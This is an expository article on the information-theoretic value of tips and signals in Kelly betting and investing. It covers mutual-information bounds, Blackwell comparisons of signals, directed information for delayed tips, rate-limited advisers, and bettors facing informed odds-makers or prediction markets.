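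### When a signal reaches the ceiling

The two inequalities in the proof become equalities only if S_p/S_m = p/m for every result that can occur. For signals, this means that if a tip makes a result 1.2 times as likely as before and that result happens, a bettor who used the tip must end up with 1.2 times as much money as one who ignored it.

Proportional betting with the whole bankroll always meets this condition, because each bettor stakes a fraction on the winner equal to their probability for it, and both receive the same payout. The condition fails when there is a take and bettors can hold cash. At a payout of 1.9, a bettor without the tip stays in cash, so one who follows the 60% tipster would need to finish with 1.2 times the starting bankroll after a correct tip and 0.8 times after a false one. The best stake, 15.6% of the bankroll, gives 1.14 and 0.84. Getting closer to the targets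 would require a larger stake, which would mean paying more of the take.

### Cash and an asset that doubles or halves

Suppose an investor can hold cash or an asset that doubles or halves each round with equal chance. Holding only cash gives no growth, and neither does holding only the asset, because its doublings and halvings cancel out. A mixture does grow. With a share b in the asset, wealth multiplies by 1 + b or 1 − b/2, and the best share is one half. If the investor restores this split every round, wealth multiplies by 1.5 or 0.75, and the growth rate is

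½ log₂ 1.5 + ½ log₂ 0.75 = 0.085 bits per round, or about 6%.

Now suppose the investor has perfect foresight. This provides one bit of information in Shannon's sense, because the two results are equally likely. The investor puts everything into the asset before it doubles and everything into cash before it halves. Wealth doubles in half the rounds and stays the same in the rest, so the growth rate is 0.5 bits per round. Foresight therefore adds 0.415 bits to the growth rate, less than half the one-bit ceiling.

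Foresight raises the probability of the actual result from a half to one, so to reach the ceiling, an informed investor would have to multiply their money by twice as much each round as an uninformed one. They do only 1.33 times as well, multiplying it by 2 rather than 1.5 when the asset doubles and by 1 rather than 0.75 when it halves. They fall short because their holdings would also have kept value in the outcome that foresight rules out. The asset they hold before it doubles would still have kept half its value in a fall, and the cash they hold before a halving would have kept all its value if the asset had doubled.

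With interest-free borrowing and short selling, which means selling a borrowed asset and buying it back later, the investor could give up this protection. Before a doubling, they could borrow as much as they own, put the total into the asset, and finish with three times their money. Before a halving, they could sell short an amount equal to their wealth and finish with 1.5 times their money. The growth rate would be ½ log₂ 3 + ½ log₂ 1.5 = 1.085 bits, exactly one bit more than without the signal. Either position would leave the investor with nothing if the forecast were wrong.

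An investor with a weaker signal doesn't need to borrow. If the asset has a chance q of doubling rather than halving, the best share to hold in it is 3q − 1, which is between zero and one when q is between one third and two thirds. A signal that is right 60% of the time moves the share to 80% or 20%, and the investor gains the signal's full 0.029 bits. If the signal is right more than two thirds of the time, the formula gives a share above one or below zero, which the investor can't hold without borrowing or short selling.

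| How often the signal is right | Mutual information (bits) | Gain in growth without borrowing (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 66.7% | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.165 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.315 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.415 |

Barron and Cover's paper proves that a horse race reaches the bound, but not that it is the only market that does. The upper half of the table shows that other markets can reach it too when the signal is weak enough that the investor never hits a limit. Cover's description of the bound in *Selected Papers on Portfolio Theory*, an annotated list of his own work, as exact if and only if the market is a horse race is therefore too strong.

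The limits also reduce the harm from mistaken beliefs. An investor who is 90% sure that the asset will double, when its chances are really even, puts everything into it and gets no growth. The mistake lowers growth by 0.085 bits per round, while the upper bound on the loss from such a mistake is 0.737 bits. In the baseball game at even money, the same false confidence lowers growth by the full 0.737 bits.

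### Information that no bet can use

The ceiling includes only information about payoffs, and a signal can carry many bits about an event that don't affect any payoff. In the race between four horses with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a wire that names the winner carries 1.75 bits. Suppose the only bet available is at even money on whether the favourite will win. The payoffs then depend on one yes-or-no question with even chances, so the wire is worth one bit per race. The other 0.75 bits identify which outsider won, which no one can bet on. A wire that names only the fastest of the three outsiders carries up to 1.5 bits about the order of finish, but it is worth nothing if the outsiders' order is unrelated to the favourite's chances.

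Information about payoffs can be useless. Barron and Cover give an example with two assets. One always returns the money invested, and the other returns either half or three quarters of it, with equal chance. A signal that reveals which loss will occur carries one bit of information about the payoffs. The investor should hold only the safe asset whatever the signal is, so the signal adds no gain.

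Even a signal about a worthwhile market can contain information an investor can't use. Lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) consider two stocks that each double or halve independently, with equal probability. An investor who keeps half their money in each grows it by 11.8% per round, or 0.161 bits. Perfect foresight about both stocks carries two bits, but it raises growth only to 0.5 bits per round, a gain of 0.339. An investor who holds only these two stocks can pick one that is about to double in three rounds out of four, but has to accept a halving in the fourth. Knowing whether both will double or both will halve doesn't help, because the investor's choice makes no difference in either case. Barron and Cover's tighter bound accounts for this by counting only information about the payoffs relative to one another, which lowers the ceiling in this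 example from 2 bits to 1.5.

A take can also make a weak signal worthless, as it does for the 52% tipster at a payout of 1.9. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) shows that, with any number of simultaneous bets, a bettor who can hold cash should stay out exactly when none of the bets has a positive expected profit. A signal that never makes any bet's expected profit positive therefore adds nothing.

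### When one signal is better for everyone

Suppose the bettor can hire one of two tipsters for the weekly baseball game. The first names a team every week and is right 60% of the time. The second names a team for only one game in ten, chosen at random, but is never wrong. The second tipster provides 0.1 bits of information per game, more than three times the first's 0.029. At even money, a bettor who reinvests should hire the second tipster and bet everything on each tip, which doubles their wealth every ten games on average.

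Kelly's gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week should choose the 60% tipster instead, who earns him 20 cents a week on average. The quiet tipster earns him a dollar one week in ten and nothing on average otherwise, which comes to 10 cents a week. Someone who enters a contest to pick the most winners should also choose the 60% tipster, because following the quiet one and guessing the rest gets only 55% right.

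Even for bettors who maximise growth, a signal with more information can be worth less when the available bets are limited. Suppose one forecaster of the asset that doubles or halves is right two thirds of the time, while a second makes a forecast in only one round out of ten but is always right. The second provides more information per round, 0.1 bits against 0.082. But because the investor can't borrow, each of the second's forecasts adds only 0.415 bits of growth, or 0.042 per round on average. The first adds the full 0.082 bits per round, about twice as much.

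David Blackwell, a mathematician at Howard University, studied when one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he proved that this is true whenever someone who sees only the better signal could produce the weaker one by adding random noise. That person can do as well as anyone who sees the weaker signal by adding the noise and then following the same plan.

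The converse is harder to prove. If one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a degraded copy of the first. Blackwell proved this in 1951 only for events with two possible results. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to all signals that can take finitely many values, and gives a new proof without that restriction.

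A quiet tipster who spoke before only one game in five, but was always right, would be better than the 60% tipster for everyone. A bettor could toss a coin whenever the quiet tipster was silent and would name the right team in 60% of games, 20% from the tips and 40% from the coin tosses, matching the 60% tipster. If the quiet tipster spoke less often, the coin tosses would not bring the total up to 60%. Adding noise to the 60% tipster's picks can never produce a tipster who is sometimes certain, so in that case neither tipster would be better for everyone.

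*Capacity Theorems for Broadcast Channels with Two Channel State Components* (2015) gives the exact limits for such a pair, where one signal is wrong with probability p and the other is never wrong but is silent with probability e. The first is a degraded copy of the second only when e is at most 2p, which is 0.8 for the 60% tipster. The second carries at least as many bits, however uneven the contest, as long as e is at most H(p), or 0.971 for the same tipster. So a tipster of the second kind who speaks before at least 3% but less than 20% of games always gives more information than the 60% tipster, though some people should still prefer the 60% tipster.

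*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a more surprising case, which can be restated as a horse race. Horses A, B and C have chances of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4 of winning. Someone has a free ticket that pays a dollar if they pick the winner, but they may pick only B or C. The table shows how often each of two wires sends "0", depending on which horse wins. Otherwise the wire sends "1".

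| Winner | Wire 1 sends "0" | Wire 2 sends "0" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 of the time | always |
| B | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time |
| C | never | never |

Wire 2 carries 0.656 bits and Wire 1 only 0.311, so at fair odds with bets on every horse, money grows more than twice as fast with Wire 2. But the holder of the free ticket wins half the time with Wire 1 and only three eighths of the time with Wire 2, because much of what Wire 2 transmits concerns A, and a ticket on A isn't available. Wire 1 is what remains of Wire 2 if its operator can't tell A from B, and this happens to make B easier to separate from C. Rauh and colleagues point out that losing a distinction this way always reduces mutual information, so one would expect a worse signal.

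The number of bits also depends on the chances before the signal arrives. In an even contest, a tipster who is right 90% of the time provides 0.531 bits, and one who gives a tip only half the time but is never wrong provides 0.5. If one team has a 90% chance of winning, the first tipster provides 0.211 bits and the second 0.234. When the first tipster names the underdog, the two teams become equally likely to win, whereas the second tipster's tip on the underdog is certain to be right. Nair's *Capacity regions of two new classes of 2-receiver broadcast channels* (2009) uses this pair as an example of two channels neither of which carries more information in every case. Kougang-Yombi and Hązła's *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (2024) calculates that when two such signals are equally informative about even contests, the one that is sometimes wrong provides at most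 0.04 bits less than the other in any other contest.

Two signals that can't be ranked singly can sometimes be ranked when there are several of each. With four independent quiet tipsters on the same game, each speaking one time in ten, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Someone who has to pick the winner using their tips is right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for someone who follows the majority of four independent 60% tipsters and tosses a coin on ties. With four or more of each, the quiet tipsters are better for every decision. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, found the general rule for events with two possible results. Apart from borderline cases, many copies of one signal are better for every decision than the same number of copies of another if and only if the first signal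 scores higher on all the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes relative entropy.

The same family measures what a signal is worth to bettors who are more or less cautious than Kelly's. *Multivariate Rényi divergences characterise betting games with multiple lotteries* (2026) considers bettors who are equally averse to risking a given fraction of their wealth, however much they have. At fair odds, a Rényi divergence gives the logarithm of the guaranteed amount that such a bettor would accept instead of betting with the signal.

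For a narrower class of decisions, signals can again be ranked by mutual information. *Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2010) considers investors who would never accept any chance of losing everything, and who can choose only among investments that have no expected profit before the signal arrives. It ranks one signal above another if, at any price where all such investors would refuse to buy the first, they would also all refuse the second. This ranking covers every pair of signals and is the same as ranking them by mutual information. The result does not cover Kelly's one-dollar gambler, who doesn't mind risk, or the holder of the free ticket, which has an expected profit before any signal arrives.

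The proof relies on one investor, who maximises the average logarithm of wealth and can make any fair bet. If this investor refuses a price, all the others refuse it too. This investor gains I(X;Y) bits from a signal, and so would pay at most a share 1 − 2^(−I) of their wealth for it. For one game, that is 2% of wealth for the 60% tipster's advice, 6.7% for an arrangement with the tipster who speaks one time in ten, and 50% for a perfect wire on an even contest. The ranking depends on the investors' initial beliefs, and Cabrales and colleagues prove that no ranking of this kind can hold for all beliefs.

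## Signals that arrive over time or through a narrow channel

The mutual information bound on a signal's value assumes that the bettor sees the whole signal before betting. Some signals arrive too late for that, and some reach the bettor only through an adviser who can pass on only a small part of them.

### When races depend on one another

Suppose two horses race every week, and last week's winner wins again 80% of the time. A tipster names a horse before each race and is right 75% of the time, whichever horse wins. If the races were independent and evenly matched, the tips would add 0.189 bits per race to the growth rate. Here they add only 0.123, because a bettor who remembers last week's result already has part of the information. Last week's winner has a 92% chance if the tipster names it, and still has a 57% chance if the tipster names the other horse.

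Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2008), in *On Directed Information and Gambling*, worked out this example and the general rule behind it. Write Xⁿ for the results of the first n races and Yⁿ for the first n signals. For a bettor who spreads the whole bankroll over the horses, proportional betting is still best, with chances that take account of all the earlier results and all the signals so far. Over n races, the signals then raise the expected logarithm of wealth by

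I(Yⁿ → Xⁿ) = Σ I(Yⁱ; Xᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹), summed over i = 1 to n.

This sum is the directed information from the signals to the results. Each term is the average number of bits by which the signals received before race i reduce the uncertainty about that race, for someone who knows the earlier results. The mutual information between the two sequences is almost the same sum:

I(Yⁿ; Xⁿ) = Σ I(Yⁿ; Xᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹).

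The sum for mutual information differs only in that every term includes all n signals, even those that arrive after race i, so directed information is never larger. When the races are independent and each signal concerns only its own race, the two sums are equal, and the gain per race is Kelly's I(X;Y).

The proof applies Kelly's argument to one race at a time, which works because the stakes on each race don't change the chances or payouts of later races. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2011) point out in the journal version, *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, that the bettor doesn't need to know how many races remain. They also extend the result to shares, where directed information is an upper limit on the gain. They prove this by applying Barron and Cover's bound on the loss from mistaken beliefs to each round.

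Bettors gain more if they receive tips early. In the two-horse example, next week's tip is also evidence about this week's race, because winners tend to repeat. A bettor who has next week's tip as well as this week's gains 0.158 bits per race instead of 0.123, and one who has tips two weeks ahead gains 0.166. A bettor who knows every future tip gains 0.168 bits, the full mutual information per race.

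Measuring how much information flows in one direction began in communication engineering. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Hans Marko, who studied two-way communication in the 1960s and applied his measures to the behaviour of two monkeys. James Massey gave directed information its present definition in 1990, for communication channels where the sender can see what the receiver got.

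### A tip that comes one race late

If the tips in the two-horse example all arrive a week late, they are worth nothing because the bettor already knows the results. The mutual information between the tips and the results is still 0.168 bits per race, because a delay does not change the long-run rate.

A signal that arrives after a race is still useful if it helps predict the next one. Suppose a vet examines both horses after every race and names the one in better condition. The vet names the winner 90% of the time, and the horse the vet names wins the next race 80% of the time, whichever horse won the last one. *Universal Estimation of Directed Information* (Jiao, Permuter and colleagues, 2012) gives formulas for a system of this form. With these numbers, the mutual information between the reports and the results is 0.463 bits per race, but the reports add only 0.105 bits to the growth rate.

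| What the bettor knows before each race | Growth at even money (bits) | Gain from the reports (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Past results only | 0.173 | none |
| Past results and the vet's report on the last race | 0.278 | 0.105 |
| All of this, and the report that the vet will make after the coming race | 0.636 | 0.463 |

Without the reports, the bettor knows that the last winner has a 74% chance of winning again. The reports let the bettor back a horse with an 80% chance. The last row of the table requires foresight, because the vet examines the horses only after the race.

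The other 0.358 bits are information about the reports that comes from the races. Someone who has just watched a race can predict the vet's next report fairly well, but nobody takes bets on the report. In general, the mutual information is the information that results give about later reports plus the information that reports give about later results. A bettor on the races can use only the second.

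A delay changes directed information but not mutual information, so a bettor can use directed information to find out how late a feed of tips is. Jiao and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a million observations, in which a signal trailed a random sequence by two steps. Their estimate of the directed information stayed close to zero until they had moved the signal forward by two steps, and it was much larger from that point on.

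They also applied their estimators to the Dow Jones index in New York and the Hang Seng index in Hong Kong from 1990 to 2011. They sorted each day's change into a rise of more than 0.8%, a fall of more than 0.8%, or anything in between. The two exchanges are never open at the same time, so it is clear which result comes first. New York's change provided much more information about the next day's change in Hong Kong than Hong Kong's change did about New York's later the same day. An investor in Hong Kong might still have gained little from this, because directed information is only an upper limit on the gain when investing in shares, and prices can jump at the opening before anyone can buy.

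Tsur and colleagues note that directed information is hard to estimate because each term depends on a history that may be long. Jiao and colleagues got some negative values for the stock indexes from two of their four methods, although directed information can't be negative. They suggest that they may have had too little data, or that the relationship between the markets may have changed over the period.

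### An adviser with a limited number of bits

A bettor may also depend on an adviser who sees a signal V but can send only a short message. Erkip and Cover (1998), in *The Efficiency of Investment Information*, asked what the adviser should send and how much growth the message could add. In their model, the adviser sees V for a long block of n bets in advance and sends nR bits before the first bet, so timing doesn't matter. The rate R can be a fraction of a bit per bet.

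For a horse race in which the bettor stakes the whole bankroll, they found that the largest possible gain in growth is

Δ(R) = the maximum of I(U;X) over all descriptions U with I(U;V) ≤ R.

The description U can depend on the outcome X only through V, since the adviser sees only V. The adviser and the bettor agree beforehand on a numbered list of random descriptions of the block, and the adviser sends U by sending the number of a description that fits. A random description fits with a probability of about 2^(−n I(U;V)), so the list needs about 2^(n I(U;V)) entries, and sending an entry's number takes about n I(U;V) bits. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) relates this to the machine learning problem of compressing data while keeping the information they carry about something else.

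An adviser who knows the winner can add one bit of growth with every bit sent, until the bettor also knows the winner. If the adviser's signal is less reliable, each bit sent adds less than one bit of growth, and each further bit adds less than the one before.

Suppose V correctly identifies the winner of an even contest 90% of the time, and bets pay even money. Sending V in full takes one bit per race and adds 0.531 bits of growth. If the adviser can send less than one bit per race, the best description is a copy of V with random errors. A copy that agrees with V 90% of the time takes 0.531 bits per race. The copy is right about the winner when V is right and the copy agrees with it, or when V is wrong and the copy differs from it. This happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so the bettor gains 1 − H(0.82) = 0.320 bits of growth per race.

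| Bits sent per race | How often the copy agrees with V | How often it names the winner | Gain in growth (bits) | Gain per bit sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.029 | 60% | 58% | 0.019 | 0.64 |
| 0.250 | 79% | 73% | 0.156 | 0.62 |
| 0.531 | 90% | 82% | 0.320 | 0.60 |
| 0.750 | 96% | 87% | 0.433 | 0.58 |
| 1.000 | 100% | 90% | 0.531 | 0.53 |

An adviser could also use 0.531 bits per race by sending V exactly before 53.1% of the races and nothing before the others, but this would add only 0.282 bits of growth. The proof that no description beats the noisy copy uses Mrs. Gerber's Lemma, by Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv. The lemma gives the least uncertainty about the outcome that can remain when a given amount of uncertainty about V remains.

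Erkip and Cover call the gain per bit at very low rates the initial efficiency. In this example it is 0.64, so the first small fraction of a bit produces a gain of at most 0.64 times its size. At such rates, the copy matches V only slightly more than half the time, and V's own errors shrink the copy's margin over 50% to 0.8 of its size. For example, 60% agreement with V becomes 58% agreement with the winner. The information in a weak signal varies with the square of that margin, so it falls to 0.8² = 0.64 of what the adviser sent.

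The same approach helps in other markets if the adviser knows the outcome but can send little information about it. In the market with cash and an asset that doubles or halves, sending a perfect forecast takes one bit per round and adds only 0.415 bits of growth. The adviser could instead send forecasts that are deliberately wrong a third of the time, which take only 0.082 bits per round and add 0.082 bits of growth. Erkip and Cover prove that an adviser who sees the market's outcome can always get one bit of growth per bit sent if the rate is low enough.

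### Why one bit at a time is less efficient

Gains close to 0.64 per bit require long messages. Suppose the adviser sees a 90% reliable signal for each of many independent races but can send only one yes-or-no message about all of them. Passing on the signal for one race is worth 0.531 bits to the bettor. If the same two horses run each time, the adviser could instead report which horse most of the signals for the next three races favour. This gives some information about all three races but is worth only 0.457 bits in total.

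Thomas Courtade and Gowtham Kumar conjectured in 2013 that no yes-or-no message, about any number of races, is worth more than the signal for a single race. Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026), in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond*, proved this for signals of any accuracy and formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Other groups proved it at about the same time, in papers including *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026) and *Dictators are most informative* (2026), where a "dictator" is a message that depends on only one signal.

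Mahdavifar and Beirami start their proof by supposing that some message is worth more than a single signal at some level of accuracy. They show that its lead would then have to keep growing as the signals became more accurate. But when the signals are perfect, a single one is worth a full bit, and no yes-or-no message can be worth more than that, so the lead can't exist.

When signals are very noisy, a message of eight or more bits can be worth more than one that uses each bit to pass on a separate signal. Mahdavifar and Beirami found descriptions that achieve this, based on Hamming codes, which engineers use to correct transmission errors. They found no such description for messages of two to seven bits, and conjecture that none exists.

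### Rare tips and the correction to Erkip and Cover

Erkip and Cover also claimed that the initial efficiency in horse races always equals the square of the maximal correlation between V and the outcome. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation obtainable by assigning numbers to the possible values of V and to the possible outcomes. In the even contest it is 0.8, so the formula gives the correct initial efficiency of 0.64.

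*On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) gives a counterexample that can be restated as a three-horse race. The adviser knows whether the ground is firm or soft, which are equally likely. On firm ground, horse A wins two thirds of the time and horse B wins the rest. On soft ground, B and C each win half the time. The overall chances are 1/3 for A, 5/12 for B and 1/4 for C, so the fair payouts are 3, 2.4 and 4.

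The square of the maximal correlation is 0.6, so Erkip and Cover's formula implies that no description can add more than 0.6 bits of growth per bit sent. But suppose the adviser tells the bettor about a few races in which the ground will certainly be soft. In those races, the bettor stakes half the bankroll on B and half on C, which multiplies the bankroll by 1.2 if B wins and by 2 if C wins. The average gain is ½ log₂ 1.2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 0.632 bits per race.

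Each of these tips takes the adviser only about one bit to send. The adviser and the bettor can agree on a numbered list of random sets of m races from a much longer block. The ground is soft in every race of a given set with probability 2^(−m), so the adviser has to look through about 2^m sets to find such a set, and its number takes about m bits to send. The bettor then knows of m races on soft ground and gains 0.632 bits on each. The same method works for firm ground, but the gain is only 0.559 bits per race.

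Anantharam and colleagues calculated the gain for several descriptions of this kind. In one, the adviser sends a tip before 40% of the races on soft ground and 10% of those on firm ground, which adds 0.611 bits of growth per bit sent. Sending it before only 4% of the races on soft ground and 0.01% of those on firm ground raises the gain to 0.630 bits per bit sent. The gain approaches 0.632 as the tips become rarer and more reliable.

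The mistake was in a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point. Erkip and Cover assumed in effect that a message with very few bits could shift the probabilities only slightly. But the number of bits is an average, so it can also be small when the adviser usually says nothing and occasionally sends a message that changes the bettor's beliefs a lot. Anantharam and colleagues trace the error to cases where a probability in the expansion is zero, which makes the derivative infinite.

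They also found the correct formula. Let p(v) be the usual probabilities of V, and let r(v) be any other probabilities that a message might lead the bettor to hold. These imply probabilities p(x) and r(x) for the outcome. The initial efficiency is

s* = the largest possible value of D(r(x)||p(x)) / D(r(v)||p(v)).

The denominator is the number of bits needed to change the bettor's beliefs about V, and the numerator is the resulting gain in growth. For a tip that the ground is soft, the fraction is 0.632 divided by 1. For any description U, the gain I(U;X) is at most s* × I(U;V), and s* is the smallest constant for which this always holds.

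Makur and Zheng (2015), in *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences*, show that the fraction approaches the square of the maximal correlation when the message changes beliefs only slightly. The squared correlation is therefore a lower bound on the initial efficiency. The 0.64 for the even contest is still correct, because Erkip and Cover derived it from Mrs. Gerber's Lemma without the faulty expansion.

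Unlike maximal correlation, s* depends on which variable the adviser sees. Anantharam and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no variables. When the adviser sees one and the bettor bets on the other, the first fraction of a bit sent raises the bettor's growth rate by 0.045 of that amount. If they swap variables, the increase is only 0.029 of it. The original claim implied that the two values would be equal. Other researchers had already relied on that claim, and Shao-Lun Huang and Lizhong Zheng had published a similar one in 2012, also false.

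## Betting against someone who also has information

Kelly's gambler gets tips over a private wire, and the bookmakers set their odds without that information. But most bettors face people who have studied the same teams, and a tip earns nothing if the odds already reflect it. The value of a tip therefore depends on what the other side knows.

### Closer to the truth than the odds

With no take and the whole bankroll spread over the outcomes, a stake of b(x) multiplies wealth by b(x)/r(x) when x happens. Multiplying and dividing by the true probability p(x) inside the logarithm gives Tune's formula for the growth rate:

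G = Σ p(x) log₂ [b(x)/r(x)] = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/r(x)] − Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/b(x)] = D(p||r) − D(p||b).

The shares b act as the bettor's own probabilities, so wealth grows only if they are closer to the truth than the odds are.

"Closer" here means closer in relative entropy. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of winning, the odds imply 50% and the bettor believes 70%. Both are off by ten percentage points, but the odds are 0.029 bits from the truth and the bettor is 0.033 bits from it, so the bettor loses about 0.004 bits per game. The bettor would break even at a belief of about 69.5%.

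*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Three outcomes have true chances of 10%, 10% and 80%. The odds imply 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster believes 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster has a better Brier score than the odds. This common measure of accuracy adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the result. But if the forecaster stakes 64%, 32% and 4% of the bankroll on the three outcomes, the average loss is 28% of the bankroll and the growth rate is −0.92 bits per bet. The forecaster gave only 4% to an outcome that happens 80% of the time, so the relative entropy from the true chances is 3.02 bits for the forecaster, against 2.10 for the odds.

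Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster with a better Brier score than the market can still expect a profit by betting differently. The forecaster buys each outcome in proportion to their probability minus the market's, and sells where the difference is negative. With contracts that pay a dollar each, the forecaster in the example could sell 16 on the first outcome, buy 22 on the second and sell 6 on the third, for an expected profit of $7. The guarantee holds only if the bets don't move the price much. It also covers only expected profit, and a bet with a positive expected profit can have a negative growth rate.

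### When the odds-maker has a signal too

Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, study a game in which the bettor and the odds-maker each receive a private signal about every outcome. Call the bettor's signal Y and the odds-maker's Z. The two commit at the same time, so the bettor chooses the stakes b(x|y) without seeing the odds, and the odds-maker chooses the implied probabilities r(x|z) without seeing the stakes. The odds-maker takes no cut and accepts any bet. The bettor's growth rate is

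G = Σ p(x,y) log₂ b(x|y) − Σ p(x,z) log₂ r(x|z).

The bettor controls only the first sum and the odds-maker only the second. Each sum is the familiar weighted sum of logarithms with a fixed total to divide, so each player does best by using the true probabilities given their own signal. Neither has to guess what the other will do. A careless odds-maker makes the bettor richer, but the bettor's best stakes stay the same. When both play their best, the growth rate is

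G = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y),

the odds-maker's remaining uncertainty minus the bettor's. This is also I(X;Y) − I(X;Z), the difference between what the two signals say about the outcome.

Arcos and colleagues prove this for the limit of many bets and leave the two-sided game with a fixed number of bets as an open problem. They assume both players know how the two signals and the outcome vary together, but because the two sums are separate, each player needs to know only the chances of each outcome given their own signal.

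Suppose the outcome is the toss of a fair coin. The bettor's signal is right 70% of the time, the odds-maker's is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The remaining uncertainty is 0.881 bits for the bettor and 0.722 bits for the odds-maker, so a bettor who must bet without seeing the odds has a growth rate of −0.159 bits per bet. Against an odds-maker with no signal, the same bettor would have a growth rate of 0.119 bits per bet.

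### Seeing the odds before betting

Bookmakers usually post their odds first, so a bettor can infer the bookmaker's signal from the odds and combine it with their own. In the coin example, the odds-maker pays 1.25 on the side its signal favours and 5 on the other.

If the signals agree, the side they favour has a 90.3% chance. If they disagree, the odds-maker's side has a 63.2% chance and the bettor's has 36.8%. The bettor now spreads the bankroll according to these combined chances.

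| Whose signal is right | How often | Bettor's wealth factor, committing blind | Bettor's wealth factor, seeing the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56% | 0.875 | 1.129 |
| Only the odds-maker's | 24% | 0.375 | 0.789 |
| Only the bettor's | 14% | 3.5 | 1.842 |
| Neither | 6% | 1.5 | 0.484 |
| Growth rate (bits per bet) | | −0.159 | 0.077 |

The bettor with the weaker signal now makes money. In general the growth rate is

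G = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z) = I(X;Y|Z),

which is the information that the bettor's signal adds for someone who already knows what is in the odds. It is never negative. It is zero if the odds-maker's signal already contains everything that the bettor's does.

A bettor who keeps some cash gets the same results by always backing the side their own signal indicates. If the signals agree, the stake is 52% of wealth at a payout of 1.25. If they disagree, it is 21% at a payout of 5, on a side the bettor expects to lose. That bet is still good because the bettor's signal raises the side's chance from the 20% implied by the odds to 36.8%. With a 5% take, the growth rate falls from 0.077 to 0.050 bits. Professional racing bettors use the same approach when they combine their own models' estimates with the public odds.

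When the bettor can see the odds, the odds-maker has to consider what they reveal. Revealing the signal does no harm in the coin example, because hiding it behind even odds would raise the bettor's growth rate to 0.119 bits. But suppose the bettor's informant knows only whether the odds-maker's signal is right this time. That knowledge alone doesn't help predict the coin, and a bettor who bet without seeing the odds would lose 0.278 bits per bet. Once the odds show which side the odds-maker favours, the bettor knows the result for certain and gains 0.722 bits per bet. An odds-maker facing this bettor should ignore the signal and always quote even odds, which would leave the bettor with nothing to gain.

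### Information as a resource

Physicists use resource theories to work out what a limited set of operations can and can't produce. They treat some operations as freely available, and anything these operations can't create from scratch counts as a resource. Arcos and colleagues apply this method to gambling, adding a third party, a referee who knows the outcomes.

In this theory, the bettor and the odds-maker can each process their own signals in any way they like, including by adding random noise, and the referee can rename the outcomes. These steps can preserve or weaken the connection between a signal and the outcome, but they can't strengthen it or create one. A bettor whose tipster is right 60% of the time can run the tips through any formula and will still have at most 0.029 bits per game. But if the odds-maker loses information by processing a signal badly, the bettor's advantage increases.

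Only a message from someone who knows the outcome can add information, so the theory counts every bit the referee sends. Arcos and colleagues use this count to describe a bet as a competition in coding. For each outcome, the odds-maker promises that the referee will send −log₂ r(x) bits, and the bettor declares that −log₂ b(x) bits will be enough to identify the outcome. The bettor can use any leftover bits to receive other messages, but pays for any extra bits needed.

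Each bit left over corresponds to a doubling of wealth. In the telegraph clerk's four-horse race, an odds-maker who thinks the horses are equally likely to win offers odds worth two bits on each. A bettor who knows the chances uses the clerk's shorter code, with one bit for the favourite, two for the next horse and three for each outsider. The bettor gains one bit if the favourite wins, which doubles their money, breaks even if the second horse wins, and loses one bit if an outsider wins, which halves their money. The average gain is 0.25 bits per race. The code must let the bettor identify every outcome without wasting any capacity, which is equivalent to requiring that the implied probabilities add up to one.

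Arcos and colleagues had to include messages because correlation alone could not explain every bet. An odds-maker can post a payout of any size on an unlikely outcome, so a single win can be far larger than you would expect from the information in the signals.

### A market made of Kelly bettors

In many markets no single person sets the odds. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, and the price serves as the implied probability. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, ask what the price will be if every trader follows the Kelly criterion. They assume that traders have their own beliefs and treat the price as given.

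The price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Each trader in effect spreads their whole bankroll over the two outcomes in proportion to their beliefs, as if betting into a racetrack pool with no take. If the traders' shares of the total wealth are wᵢ and their beliefs are pᵢ, a fraction Σ wᵢpᵢ of the money is on "yes". The winners divide the whole pool, so this fraction is the price.

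When the event happens, trader i's share of the wealth changes from wᵢ to wᵢpᵢ/Σ wⱼpⱼ. This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, with wealth in place of probability. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) gives an example in which two forecasters, Bob and Alice, start with $50 each. Bob gives the home team an 80% chance and Alice gives it 50%, so the price is 65 cents, and Bob bets $21.43 against Alice. He ends up with $61.54 if the home team wins and $28.57 if it loses. Someone who initially thought the two forecasters were equally likely to be right would, by Bayes' rule, give Bob a 61.5% chance of being right after a win and 28.6% after a loss.

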